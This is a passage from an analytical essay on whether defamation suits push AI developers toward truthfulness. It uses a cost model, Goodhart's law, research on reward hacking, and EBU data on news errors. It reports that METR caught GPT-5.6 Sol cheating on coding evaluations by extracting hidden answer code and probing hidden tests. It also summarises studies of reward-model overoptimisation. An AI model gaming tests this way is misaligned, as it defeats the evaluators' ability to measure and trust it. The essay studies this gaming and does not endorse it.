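| The filter in the example | 0.90 | $333m |

The two middle values assume every suit costs the same, which is certainly wrong. If Google had a one-in-three chance of paying Wolf River Electric $110 million, the low end of Wolf River's claim, that suit alone would add about $37 million to Google's exposure, enough to exceed the lowest threshold in the table. Courts have awarded very little so far, so most developers' exposure is probably well below these thresholds. But one large verdict could quickly change their estimates.

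A developer that cannot predict who will sue also has a reason to choose something between a name filter and general work. Suppose it could spend $1 million to check only the answers that make claims about people, and that this removed 60% of kind A. The check would save $3 million in legal costs without anyone having to guess who might sue, but it would have no effect on kind B. The comparison with sources that the Munich court had in mind could work this way if a developer ran it only on answers that name a person or a company. The argument from unpredictability is therefore strong evidence that lawsuits can improve what AI systems say about people, but weaker evidence that they improve what AI systems say about medicine.

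### When courts reward the work itself

The threshold falls if courts treat the $10 million of general work as due care. Under a negligence rule, as Shavell explains, an injurer who has taken due care pays nothing even when an accident happens. General work would therefore save the developer all of the exposure that patches leave, instead of 30% of it. It would pay for itself when (1 − f)L exceeds $10 million, so L must exceed about $10.5 million at f = 0.05 or $100 million at f = 0.9.

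The Walters ruling is a step in this direction, but OpenAI still had to pay its lawyers, so due care does not remove all legal costs.

Shavell also points out that if a court cannot observe some part of an injurer's care, it cannot include that part in the negligence standard, so the injurer has no legal reason to get it right. A judge in a defamation case can see a warning under the chat box and hear an expert describe the training, but she has little occasion to ask how carefully the developer tested answers about drug interactions.

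Strict liability solves this problem in Shavell's model, because an injurer that always pays has to consider anything that affects the harm. It would not help with kind B here, since a developer that is strictly liable for defamation still pays nothing for an error that defames nobody.

### Customers who bear the harm and leave

Developers also lose money when customers notice errors and go elsewhere. Let a be the share of kind B's harm that falls on the developer in this way. General work prevents $30 million of that harm, so after the filter it pays when:

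$0.15 million + a × $30 million > $10 million

This requires *a* to exceed about 0.33. Without the filter the threshold would be about 0.28, so the filter makes general work slightly harder to justify even for a developer that listens to its customers. If the average error of kind B did $5 of harm instead of $1, the threshold with the filter would fall to about 0.07.

Whether a is that high probably depends on who the customers are. A company that uses a chatbot to draft reports may find the errors, count the hours its staff spend correcting them, and switch to a competitor. Someone who gets a wrong treaty date may never find out. Harm to third parties, such as the patient of a doctor who relied on a false answer, affects the developer only if the doctor traces the mistake to the chatbot and changes products.

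Legal and commercial pressure add together, so lawsuits can matter even where they would not justify general work on their own. With L at $20 million and f at 0.43, general work saves about $3.4 million in legal costs, and it is worthwhile if the developer bears at least about 22% of kind B's harm. Without legal pressure, the developer would need to bear 33%. The threat of lawsuits would therefore lead a developer that bears 25% to choose general work, which would help users with questions about medicine as well as people with reputations to protect.

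### Raising damages to cover undetected harm

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They would set the total award at the harm divided by the probability of liability. If a company is held liable for only one in four of the $1,000 harms it causes, an award of $4,000 each time makes it pay an average of $1,000 per harm.

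In the example, the developer's legal cost for a kind A error is half the harm the error causes. Suppose all of that cost is damages. Doubling the awards would then raise it to $1,000 per error, and the developer would value removing kind A errors as much as society does. The developer would gain $8.9 million from the filter. But general work after the filter would save only $0.3 million in legal costs, still far less than the work would cost.

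The multiplier has no effect on kind B, because doubling a legal cost of zero leaves it at zero. Where no claim exists, the probability of liability is zero, so dividing the harm by that probability cannot produce a usable award. Polinsky and Shavell address injurers who sometimes escape a liability that the law imposes, but the law imposes no liability on a developer that gives someone a wrong treaty date.

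A court could try to compensate by raising awards for kind A further. For general work to save the developer money once the filter is in place, the court would have to multiply the legal cost by about 67, to more than $33,000 for an error that does $1,000 of harm. A developer facing awards that large would have a strong reason to refuse to discuss people at all.

Even within kind A, the right multiplier varies from person to person. The contractor described earlier had a 1-in-16 chance of suing over an invented conviction, and the retired man had a 1-in-40,000 chance. If the harm to each were $1,000, the right award would be $16,000 for her and $40 million for him. If both awards used the same multiplier, the developer's expected legal cost would be 2,500 times as high for the contractor as for the retired man.

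US law would not allow the larger award. The Supreme Court has used ten times compensatory damages as a ceiling on punitive damages, which Calandrillo (2012) says makes no economic sense. Under that ceiling, a victim could receive at most eleven times the loss, including compensation. The developer would then expect to pay about 69% of the harm to the contractor and 0.03% of the harm to the retired man.

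Sharkey (2013) writes in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* that the Supreme Court has also all but rejected economic deterrence as a reason for punitive damages and increasingly treats them as retribution. She adds that state courts and legislatures keep some freedom to pursue deterrence. Juries might struggle with the calculation even if judges allowed it. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, Viscusi gave formulas of this kind to 353 people eligible for jury service, and few reached the correct figures. Many dropped the formula when a plaintiff's lawyer suggested a number or when they read about similar awards in the media.

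Corrective taxes and regulation, which Shavell treats as alternatives to liability, do not depend on a victim coming forward. If a regulator estimated the system's errors from a random sample of answers and charged the developer more than about 33 cents for each error of kind B, general work would be worth its cost even after the filter. The regulator would have to keep the sample unpredictable, or the developer could improve only the answers it expected the regulator to check.

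### What the model leaves out

The model has no term for reputation, but a false accusation can embarrass a developer even if nobody sues. If newspapers mostly report invented crimes, bad publicity makes kind A worse for the developer and the filter more attractive. If they also report bad medical advice, the publicity gives the developer a reason to work on kind B.

The model also assigns no cost to refusals. Suppose the filter blocks nine true statements for every false one, as in the earlier example about Brian Hood. Removing 9,000 falsehoods would then deprive users of 81,000 correct answers. If each correct answer were worth more than about $110, society would be better off without the filter. Most answers are surely worth less than that, but an employer who needs to know about a real fraud conviction might value the answer at much more.

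Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Costly Litigation and Optimal Damages*, note that the social cost of a harmful event includes the cost of litigating it as well as the harm. If half of the $5 million legal cost in the example were lawyers' fees, the filter would save society a further $2.25 million by preventing disputes, but general work would still do society more good.

Finally, some people sue over statements that are true. Suppose the system also makes 5,000 accurate but unflattering statements a year, each with a legal cost of $200 and a value to readers of $50. For these statements, h is negative and l is positive. Blocking all of them would save the developer $1 million and cost readers $250,000. Higher damages could give the developer more reason to block them.

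## How the argument relates to specification gaming in machine learning

A developer that responds to a legal threat by filtering a name lowers its litigation risk, but its model keeps making the same kinds of error. AI systems often find similar shortcuts during training. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. When the objective is a numerical reward, they also call it reward hacking.

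*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a robotic arm that researchers wanted to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Lifting and placing the block was difficult, so the arm flipped it over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the reward, not the learning algorithm, and warn that a better algorithm may find loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

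METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a newer case in June 2026 when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same test software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

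The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. When METR counted them as failures, as it usually does, the time horizon was 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust and adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

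METR could at least look for cheating and decide how to count it, but when a developer's legal costs fall, nobody routinely checks whether its model gave better answers or the developer just blocked a list of names.

### Four ways the measure can fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. In their basic model, a regulator cares about a goal but has to act on a metric. When the model is applied to lawsuits, the regulator is anyone who relies on courts to make AI truthful, and the metric is low litigation risk. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) uses the same four variants to discuss business practices, so they are not limited to machine learning.

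In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so a good score partly reflects luck. Suppose a careless developer's errors lead to two lawsuits a year on average, a careful developer's lead to one, and the suits arrive independently. The careless developer has about a 14% chance of a year without a suit, and the careful one about 37%. Someone who initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be either type, then sees one year without a suit, should be only about 73% confident that the developer is careful. These figures are invented, but real suits are so rare that luck probably matters a great deal.

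Luck weakens the signal without reversing it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests this is the easiest variant to overcome, because an observer can use Bayes' rule to account for the noise. More years of data would also help.

The extremal variant arises when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that may read too low in winds stronger than they can tolerate. Ordinary care, such as general accuracy work, reduces litigation risk and falsehoods together. A developer under heavy legal pressure looks for larger reductions in legal risk. The filter in the worked example cuts legal costs by 90% while barely reducing falsehoods, but an observer who had seen only ordinary care would expect 90% fewer falsehoods too. A very clean legal record is therefore a reason to look for filters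 before concluding that a model is accurate.

Causal failures come from changing the metric without changing what normally causes it to change. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a teacher who alters students' grades, which does nothing for their learning. False statements cause legal claims, so making fewer of them reduces claims, but a company can also reduce claims without making its AI more truthful. Microsoft moved Jeffery Battle's suit into arbitration, and a legislature could end most such suits by granting AI companies immunity, but neither step corrects a false answer. A name filter is a mixed case because it does remove falsehoods about the listed person from the app.

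An intervention that makes AI systems more truthful can also make the number of lawsuits a poorer guide to which developer's systems are most truthful. If developers trained their models to guess less, the models would make fewer errors, both dangerous and harmless. Whether the remaining errors led to lawsuits would then depend more on other things, such as who could afford a lawyer.

In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, someone with different goals exploits the metric. A businessman convicted of fraud could threaten to sue over accurate answers about his conviction. If the developer blocks his name because that is the cheapest response, its litigation risk falls, but users lose true information. Requiring people who bring baseless claims to pay the developer's legal costs would reduce this problem, but it would also deter some people with good claims and little money.

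The developer can exploit the metric too. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version of this a cobra effect, after a story they treat as possibly untrue. British officials in India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Damages create a similar incentive, and a developer can avoid them with a name filter without serving the wider goal of truthfulness. The comparison exaggerates the harm, because breeding cobras made the original problem worse, while a filter adds no falsehoods.

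### Whether litigation risk is a hackable proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a formal test. Let J₁(x) be the score of option x on the proxy and J₂(x) its score on the true objective. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of options, if the set contains an x and a y such that:

J₁(x) < J₁(y) and J₂(x) > J₂(y)

Switching from x to y then improves the proxy and worsens the true objective.

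Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the owner rewards it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, any change in which rooms it cleans that raises its reward will leave at least as many rooms clean. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, it can raise its reward by cleaning the attic instead of both other rooms, which leaves one clean room instead of two. Roughly, a proxy can safely omit things if together they matter less than any single thing it includes. Litigation risk does badly by this standard, since in the worked example it covers errors that do $10 million of harm and omits errors that do $100 million.

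The options in that example leave these totals, before the cost of the fixes:

| Option | Legal cost that remains | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | $5m | $110m |
| Filter only | $0.5m | $101m |
| General work only | $3.5m | $77m |
| Both | $0.35m | $70.7m |

The filter alone results in lower legal costs than general work alone ($0.5 million against $3.5 million) but more harm ($101 million against $77 million), so the proxy is hackable. This is still true when the cost of the fixes is included. The developer's total would be $0.6 million with the filter and $13.5 million with general work, while society's would be $101.1 million and $87 million.

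The two measures rank every other pair in the table the same way. A developer that starts with no fix and adds the filter reduces both legal cost and harm, and adding general work to the filter reduces both again. Harm rises only if a developer replaces general work with the filter. Skalse and colleagues define hackability by what could go wrong under some sequence of changes, so meeting their definition is not evidence that any developer has made that replacement.

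Almost any proxy is hackable if the set of options is rich enough. Skalse and colleagues show that when an agent can mix its options in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks everything the same way as the true objective, or if one of the two is constant. Litigation risk would meet this condition only if the ratio of legal cost to harm were the same for every kind of error. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan consider the condition too restrictive because failing to reach the best possible outcome is not necessarily reward hacking.

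Laidlaw and colleagues use a different threshold, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The proxy must first correlate with the true objective under some reference behaviour. It is then hackable if optimising it leaves the true objective worse off than the reference behaviour did. The answer for litigation risk depends on what the developer would have done without the legal threat:

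- If it would have done nothing, the filter reduces harm from $110 million to $101 million, so this is not hacking.
- If it would have done general work for commercial reasons and the threat made it switch to the filter, harm rises from $77 million to $101 million, which is hacking.
- If it would have done nothing but the filter also blocks many valuable true answers, users could end up worse off than before, and this too would be hacking.

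The argument therefore meets Skalse's definition of hacking almost automatically, but whether it meets Laidlaw's depends on facts about real developers. The milder conclusion, that pressure on litigation risk "need not improve" truthfulness, can hold without hacking in Laidlaw's sense, because it requires only that truthfulness stay roughly the same.

### What happens when training pushes a proxy too far

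Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a reward model. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its scores "gold". They used it to label about 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

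They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the training process repeatedly adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from where they started. The gold scores fitted these curves, with different values of α and β for each method:

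Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Both curves rise and then fall, and the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak when the proxy is used to choose among about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, the gold score would have lost about a third of that gain, although the proxy score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it at up to 60,000.

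Gao and colleagues also relate their curves to the four variants. They link noise to α and attribute most of β, which produces the decline, to the extremal variant. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation. They did not expect the experiment to capture the adversarial variant, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to reveal hidden tests suggest that this limitation no longer applies.

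Later work found the pattern beyond the original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve found for reinforcement learning to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the last.

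In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using a weaker AI judge to mark each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias would not make its score fall as the other rose. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites separate work in which models met a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their answers declined.

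Yang and colleagues tried to fix this by ignoring a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model could not rely on any one criterion. This reduced the drop in the science score from 21.5 points to between 16.4 and 18. Their reasoning loosely resembles the argument that developers must improve generally because they cannot predict who will sue. But every criterion in the rubric had some chance of counting, whereas a wrong treaty date has no chance of leading to a defamation suit.

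*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists several possible effects of optimising an imperfect proxy besides a rise and fall in true performance, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. A proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising it does no damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

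The amount of information behind the proxy also matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min{log M, K}

M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is how far the model may move from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds no achievable gain and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. M ranged from 600 to 300,000 in the experiments, and under the formula that 500-fold increase raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Courts have issued a handful of rulings, and plaintiffs do not choose their cases to teach developers about accuracy in general. The formula does not apply directly to lawsuits, but it gives some reason to doubt that so little information could guide much improvement.

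Nobody has published a comparable curve for lawsuits, but the worked example gives a hypothetical one, with steps instead of a hump. When legal pressure is very low, the developer does nothing and harm stays at $110 million. Once the legal cost per error exceeds about 2% of the example's figure, the developer buys the filter and harm falls to $101 million. Harm stays there until the legal cost reaches about 67 times the example's figure, when general work becomes worthwhile and harm falls to $70.7 million. Between those two thresholds, extra pressure doesn't change the amount of harm, as in the weak form of Goodhart's law. Extra pressure would make outcomes worse only if it had some other effect, such as causing refusals that deprive users of valuable answers or moving engineers from general work to dealing with complaints.

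### How a company differs from a model in training

The robotic arm had only the reward to guide it, but a developer also wants customers, and some of its engineers presumably care about accuracy for its own sake. In the numerical model, a developer that bears about a third of the harm from ordinary errors does the general work regardless of lawsuits. A trained system's exploitation of its reward is therefore weak evidence of how often a company would sacrifice its other goals to reduce legal costs.

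Litigation also exerts much weaker optimisation pressure than machine learning training does. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that Goodhart effects depend on how strongly the proxy is optimised. A training run may score thousands of answers in a few hours, while a developer might receive a few serious legal threats in a year. Litigation avoidance and truthfulness may therefore still improve together.

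Unlike a robotic arm in training, a company can find a shortcut without trial and error. Its lawyers can see that blocking a name will probably end a dispute, and its engineers can foresee that the model will keep making similar mistakes about other people. The company might use this foresight to fix the underlying problem, or to exploit the gap between avoiding litigation and being truthful more deliberately than the arm could. The analogy gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

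Recent models make the contrast less sharp. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment, so some models may also consider how people will score them. A model's cheating is still evidence about that model, whereas a developer's choices also depend on managers, budgets and competitors.

### When a legal target enters training

The two kinds of optimisation can also combine. Suppose a developer worried about lawsuits adds a criterion to its training rubric that answers must make no damaging claim about a named person. An AI judge applies the criterion to millions of answers, and training reinforces those that pass. The developer is using legal risk as a proxy for truthfulness, and the judge's marks as a proxy for legal risk. The model could pass by checking its claims, but also by hinting at an accusation without stating it, or by refusing to answer. Legal risk could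 also shape the model through its training data, for instance if lawyers chose which sample answers it should imitate.

Refusal is an obvious danger of training a model to avoid litigation, because an empty answer contains no damaging claim. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) shows how a reward can produce non-answers. Sahoo and Shenk trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 test questions, the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but the 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers.

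Sahoo and Shenk prove that, under certain assumptions, never answering is the best strategy when the reward does not penalise it. Their experiment is less conclusive because the reward favoured long responses and the software cut them off at 256 tokens (units of text), so many may have ended before reaching the answer. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from a learned tendency to avoid answering.

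A developer could prevent mass refusal by also rewarding useful answers, which commercial developers have a strong incentive to do. It could also broaden the criterion so that the judge penalises any factual claim the model cannot support. Legal pressure would then improve answers about drugs as well as people. But a criterion limited to named people could instead teach the model to be careful only when a name appears. The experiments on rubrics and legal questions did not test a criterion based on legal risk, and there is no public evidence that developers train on one.

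### Gaming or ordinary prioritising

Defamation law exists to protect reputations, and a filter that stops ChatGPT from calling Brian Hood a criminal serves that purpose. The filter is therefore not "gaming" the law, since that word implies that someone has defeated the purpose of a rule. It falls short only of the hope that lawsuits would make AI truthful on every subject, which no court promised.

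A developer that fixes legally dangerous errors first may also be using its money well. In the worked example, the filter prevents $90 of harm for every dollar it costs, and general work prevents $3.30. A developer that cared only about the public and had $1 million to spend would also buy the filter, so an outsider could not tell from the purchase whether the developer cared about victims or legal bills. The outsider could tell only afterwards, because a public-spirited developer would look for money to do the general work, while one minimising its own costs would stop.

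Krakovna and colleagues face a similar difficulty with trained systems. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable tricks to welcome discoveries, and say they have no objective way to separate the two. A developer's conduct is sometimes easier to classify. It is fair to call it gaming if the developer knows that its model makes the same error about many people, corrects the error only for those who have lawyers, and then cites the drop in complaints as proof that the model has become more accurate.

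## The false statements that lawsuits leave alone

A developer that fixes only the legally dangerous errors leaves most of its system's falsehoods in place. This matters in practice only if the remaining errors do real harm. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that the remaining errors include those that pose the greatest risk. They call such output careless speech, meaning plausible, confident text with subtle inaccuracies whose harm accumulates.

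### Careless speech

On their definition, text is careless speech if it responds to a factual question in a form that an average user would reasonably take as true, and if it has at least one of these faults:

- It contains false or invented statements.
- It relies mainly on one viewpoint in an established debate.
- It is correct but omits context that readers need.
- It gives no sign of uncertainty.
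- It cites no sources, cites sources that it is not based on, or summarises them wrongly.

Some of these faults can occur in an answer that is entirely true. A history of philosophy that covers only Western thinkers might contain no false sentences and still count as careless speech. A system could therefore reduce F, the number of falsehoods, to zero and still produce plenty of careless speech.

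Wachter and colleagues worry more about subtle errors than obvious ones because readers are less likely to catch them. If a chatbot claims that Napoleon telephoned his generals, most readers will stop trusting the answer. But a slightly wrong account of which patients should avoid a drug looks much like a correct one, and perhaps only a pharmacist would notice the error. A confident tone makes the problem worse. They cite experiments in which people found fast, confident speech persuasive, and others in which the people who rate answers during training found assertive ones more believable. They add that researchers still need to establish how strong and general these effects are.

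The harm accumulates because generated text ends up on websites and developers train later models on it. An error that many pages repeat starts to look like a consensus. Wachter and colleagues give the example of the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote most of it by translating English sentences word by word, and few people checked his entries. When the researchers had ChatGPT answer in Scots in January 2024, it wrote as though Scots were accented English. They treat this as the same kind of damage to public knowledge, though ChatGPT could have learned the habit from many other pages that imitate a Scottish accent.

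The evidence for the larger claim is thin. Image models deteriorate when developers train them repeatedly on their own output, and Wachter and colleagues expect the same of text. They concede that the harms of careless speech are hard to quantify, so their view that subtle errors do more harm than obvious ones is a judgement. That comparison also leaves out injuries to individuals, such as harm to a patient who takes the wrong dose, because they consider these a matter for existing law.

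One of their own examples of careless speech is not subtle. In December 2023 someone asked Microsoft's Bing why former British prime minister Boris Johnson had faced an indictment. No one had indicted him, but Bing invented a scandal to explain the indictment. That is an accusation of crime against an identifiable living person, so careless speech and defamation overlap.

### Why libel law does not reach it

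A libel victim can point to lost customers or a damaged reputation. Careless speech mostly harms the person who believes it and, later, everyone who relies on public knowledge that it has made slightly worse. Wachter and colleagues compare this to environmental damage, which is also spread across so many people that no individual has much of a claim.

"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" finds no general duty to tell the truth in European Union law. Freedom of expression protects incorrect statements too, and courts ask whether a statement is true mainly when it conflicts with someone else's rights, such as privacy or reputation. Advertisers, scientists and archives have limited duties of accuracy, but these rarely extend to a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell users that they are dealing with a chatbot, but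 this does not help users judge whether an answer is correct.

*Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) reaches mostly negative conclusions but finds some hope in the litigation over autocomplete. The precedent it finds most promising is a 2013 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. When users typed the name of a food-supplement company's chairman into Google, autocomplete suggested "fraud" and "Scientology", neither of which had any basis in fact. The court held Google responsible for the suggestions, partly because users expect them to have some real connection with the name.

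But the decision is a weak basis for a duty of truthfulness, for the same reason as the defamation suits described earlier. The chairman won because the suggestions damaged his reputation. The court also said that Google need not filter suggestions in advance. It has to act only once it learns of a violation, and must then prevent similar ones. A developer could meet that obligation with a patch for each person who complains. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge both limits and doubt that the court would protect anyone against output that harms nobody's reputation.

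In their paper, they also make a broader version of Wachter's remark about incentives, quoted earlier from the University of Oxford's announcement. They write that developers build guardrails to reduce their own liability, not to make systems tell the truth. This is nearly the whole argument about lawsuits, but they offer it as a diagnosis in their closing pages, without internal documents or budgets to support it. They also put at least as much blame on designing models for engagement and ease of use. If that is the main cause, developers would neglect accuracy even if nobody could sue.

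They also point out that guardrails can do harm. A model that refuses to discuss violence against an ethnic group helps erase that history. They compare this to the ancient punishment of removing a disgraced person's name and face from inscriptions, paintings and coins. Jonathan Turley made a similar complaint about ChatGPT's name filter.

### A duty to minimise careless speech

Wachter and colleagues want lawmakers to require providers of specialised and general-purpose models to minimise careless speech. Developers would have to align their models with reliable sources, and draw on a range of them instead of repeating whatever appears most often in the training data. They would also have to report on how they did this and involve the public in decisions about contentious topics. The University of Oxford's announcement also lists disclosing training data and building fact checks and confidence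 scores into answers.

Someone has to decide what is true before anyone can enforce such a duty. A regulator can look up the date of a treaty, but many statements are harder to check. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) observes that a statement may be vague, ambiguous or subjective, or may concern a factual question on which there is no consensus. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), comparing answers with a fixed set of reference answers does not solve the problem, because an answer can match a dataset without being true, and a rising score can hide this. A model that perfectly reproduced an outdated medical textbook would score well on a test drawn from it.

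Wachter and colleagues try to avoid the problem with a duty that would govern how developers investigate, debate and justify claims. No single body, public or private, would decide what is true, which answers the worry about an official truth. Mittelstadt argues in the Oxford announcement that the present arrangement is no better, since a few large companies already decide which sources are reliable and which topics are off limits.

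But procedural rules are also easier to game. A developer could add a sentence about uncertainty to every answer, attach five links and mention a dissenting view. Each step would address one of the faults in the definition, but the answer could still contain the same errors. Training on a proxy of this kind can go badly wrong. In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment with legal questions, rewarding citations and jargon produced a model that mostly failed to answer. A requirement to represent several viewpoints could add falsehoods if a developer applied it to settled questions. Wachter and colleagues limit it mainly to well-established debates, so someone would have to decide whether a given debate qualifies.

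A truth duty would therefore be another imperfect proxy for truthfulness. But it would cover more false statements than defamation law does, including errors as minor as a wrong treaty date.

### The standard in *Truthful AI*

Evans and colleagues would judge the output itself more directly than Wachter and colleagues would, by checking whether a statement was unacceptably likely to be false and whether the system could feasibly have recognised this. The table compares how the three approaches would treat some typical errors. The entries are inferences from the definitions, since no court or regulator has applied either of the newer approaches.

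| Output | Defamation law | Duty to minimise careless speech | Negligent-falsehood standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented conviction | Covered, if the person can prove the other elements | Covered | Covered, if the system could have recognised the error |
| Wrong advice about two drugs | Not covered | Covered | Covered on the same condition |
| A true answer that omits vital context | Rarely covered | Covered | Not covered |
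| A one-sided history with no false sentence | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A false claim that no system could have detected | Covered if it defames someone, subject to the rules on fault | Covered if it appears authoritative | Not covered |

The negligent-falsehood standard is narrower than careless speech but easier to test. An assessor can check a statement and ask whether the system had the means to know better, without having to decide whether a history of philosophy was balanced. Developers could also train for it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* lists methods proposed by Evans and colleagues, including training on curated text, rewarding true and suitably cautious claims, and adversarial training. The survey also notes that any such standard needs exceptions, because users sometimes want false statements, as in fiction.

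A narrow standard is easier to evade. *Truthfulness standards and credibility* lists ways of misleading people that fall outside the direct scope of the standard, including emotional manipulation, implicit suggestion and "not-quite-negligent falsehoods". Its main concern is systems that gain something by misleading users, and it expects most tasks to include some situations where misleading the user improves performance. A chatbot optimized only for high ratings could learn to imply falsehoods instead of stating them. This is less of a worry for accidental errors, the main subject here, although training a model to avoid false statements could still teach it to be vague.

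Evans and colleagues recognise that whoever evaluates truthfulness could come under political influence. In the comments on their Alignment Forum post, one reader suggests having several competing evaluation bodies and letting users choose among them or opt out. Another asks whether this would divide the internet into camps with their own approved facts. Competing evaluators would probably agree about drug interactions, but they would disagree about politics, where people would also be most tempted to take control of a truthfulness standard.

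### How often answers about the news are wrong

News questions give one measure of how much error remains. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with the BBC. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 22 public media organisations in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. They asked the assistants common questions, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?", and collected 3,000 answers. Journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to the German broadcaster DW.

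The full report by the EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common cause and affected 31%. The EBU's press release (2025) reports major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% of answers, which is the figure closest to a rate of falsehood. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 81% of answers had a problem if minor ones are included.

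Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming all four gave the same number of answers. Most of the difference came from sourcing.

A wrong answer about presidential term limits defames nobody, but some sourcing errors can damage a named news organisation's reputation by attributing a false claim to it. The Indian news agency ANI made this complaint about ChatGPT in court. A broadcaster credited with an invented quotation has a reputation for accuracy to protect and lawyers to help protect it, whereas a reader given outdated information has no legal claim and usually doesn't know that anything went wrong. If legal pressure were the only influence on developers, they would probably fix the misattributions first.

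The graders worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for readers, which may have made them stricter, although hiding the assistants' names kept them from favouring one over another. The study also did not cover AI Overviews, the Google product behind several of the lawsuits, so these rates do not apply to it. The EBU cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 7% of people who read news online, and 15% of those under 25, used AI assistants for it.

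### Why models make fewer errors about prominent subjects

Models make fewer errors about prominent subjects, even subjects that nobody would sue over. People with a reputation and a lawyer are more likely to sue, but if models made fewer errors about prominent people, that would not by itself show that developers had worked hardest where the legal danger was greatest.

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked three models who had written particular academic papers. They started from 1.92 million papers and drew a sample of 9,108 across eight disciplines, from medicine to mathematics, and thirteen levels of citation. Each prompt gave a paper's title and year and asked for its authors. A program compared the names in the answer with the real ones and calculated an error rate:

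(H + U) / (M + H + U)

M is the number of authors the model named correctly, H the number it invented, and U the number it missed. If a paper has three authors and the model names one of them and one invented author, then M = 1, H = 1 and U = 2, and the error rate is 3/4.

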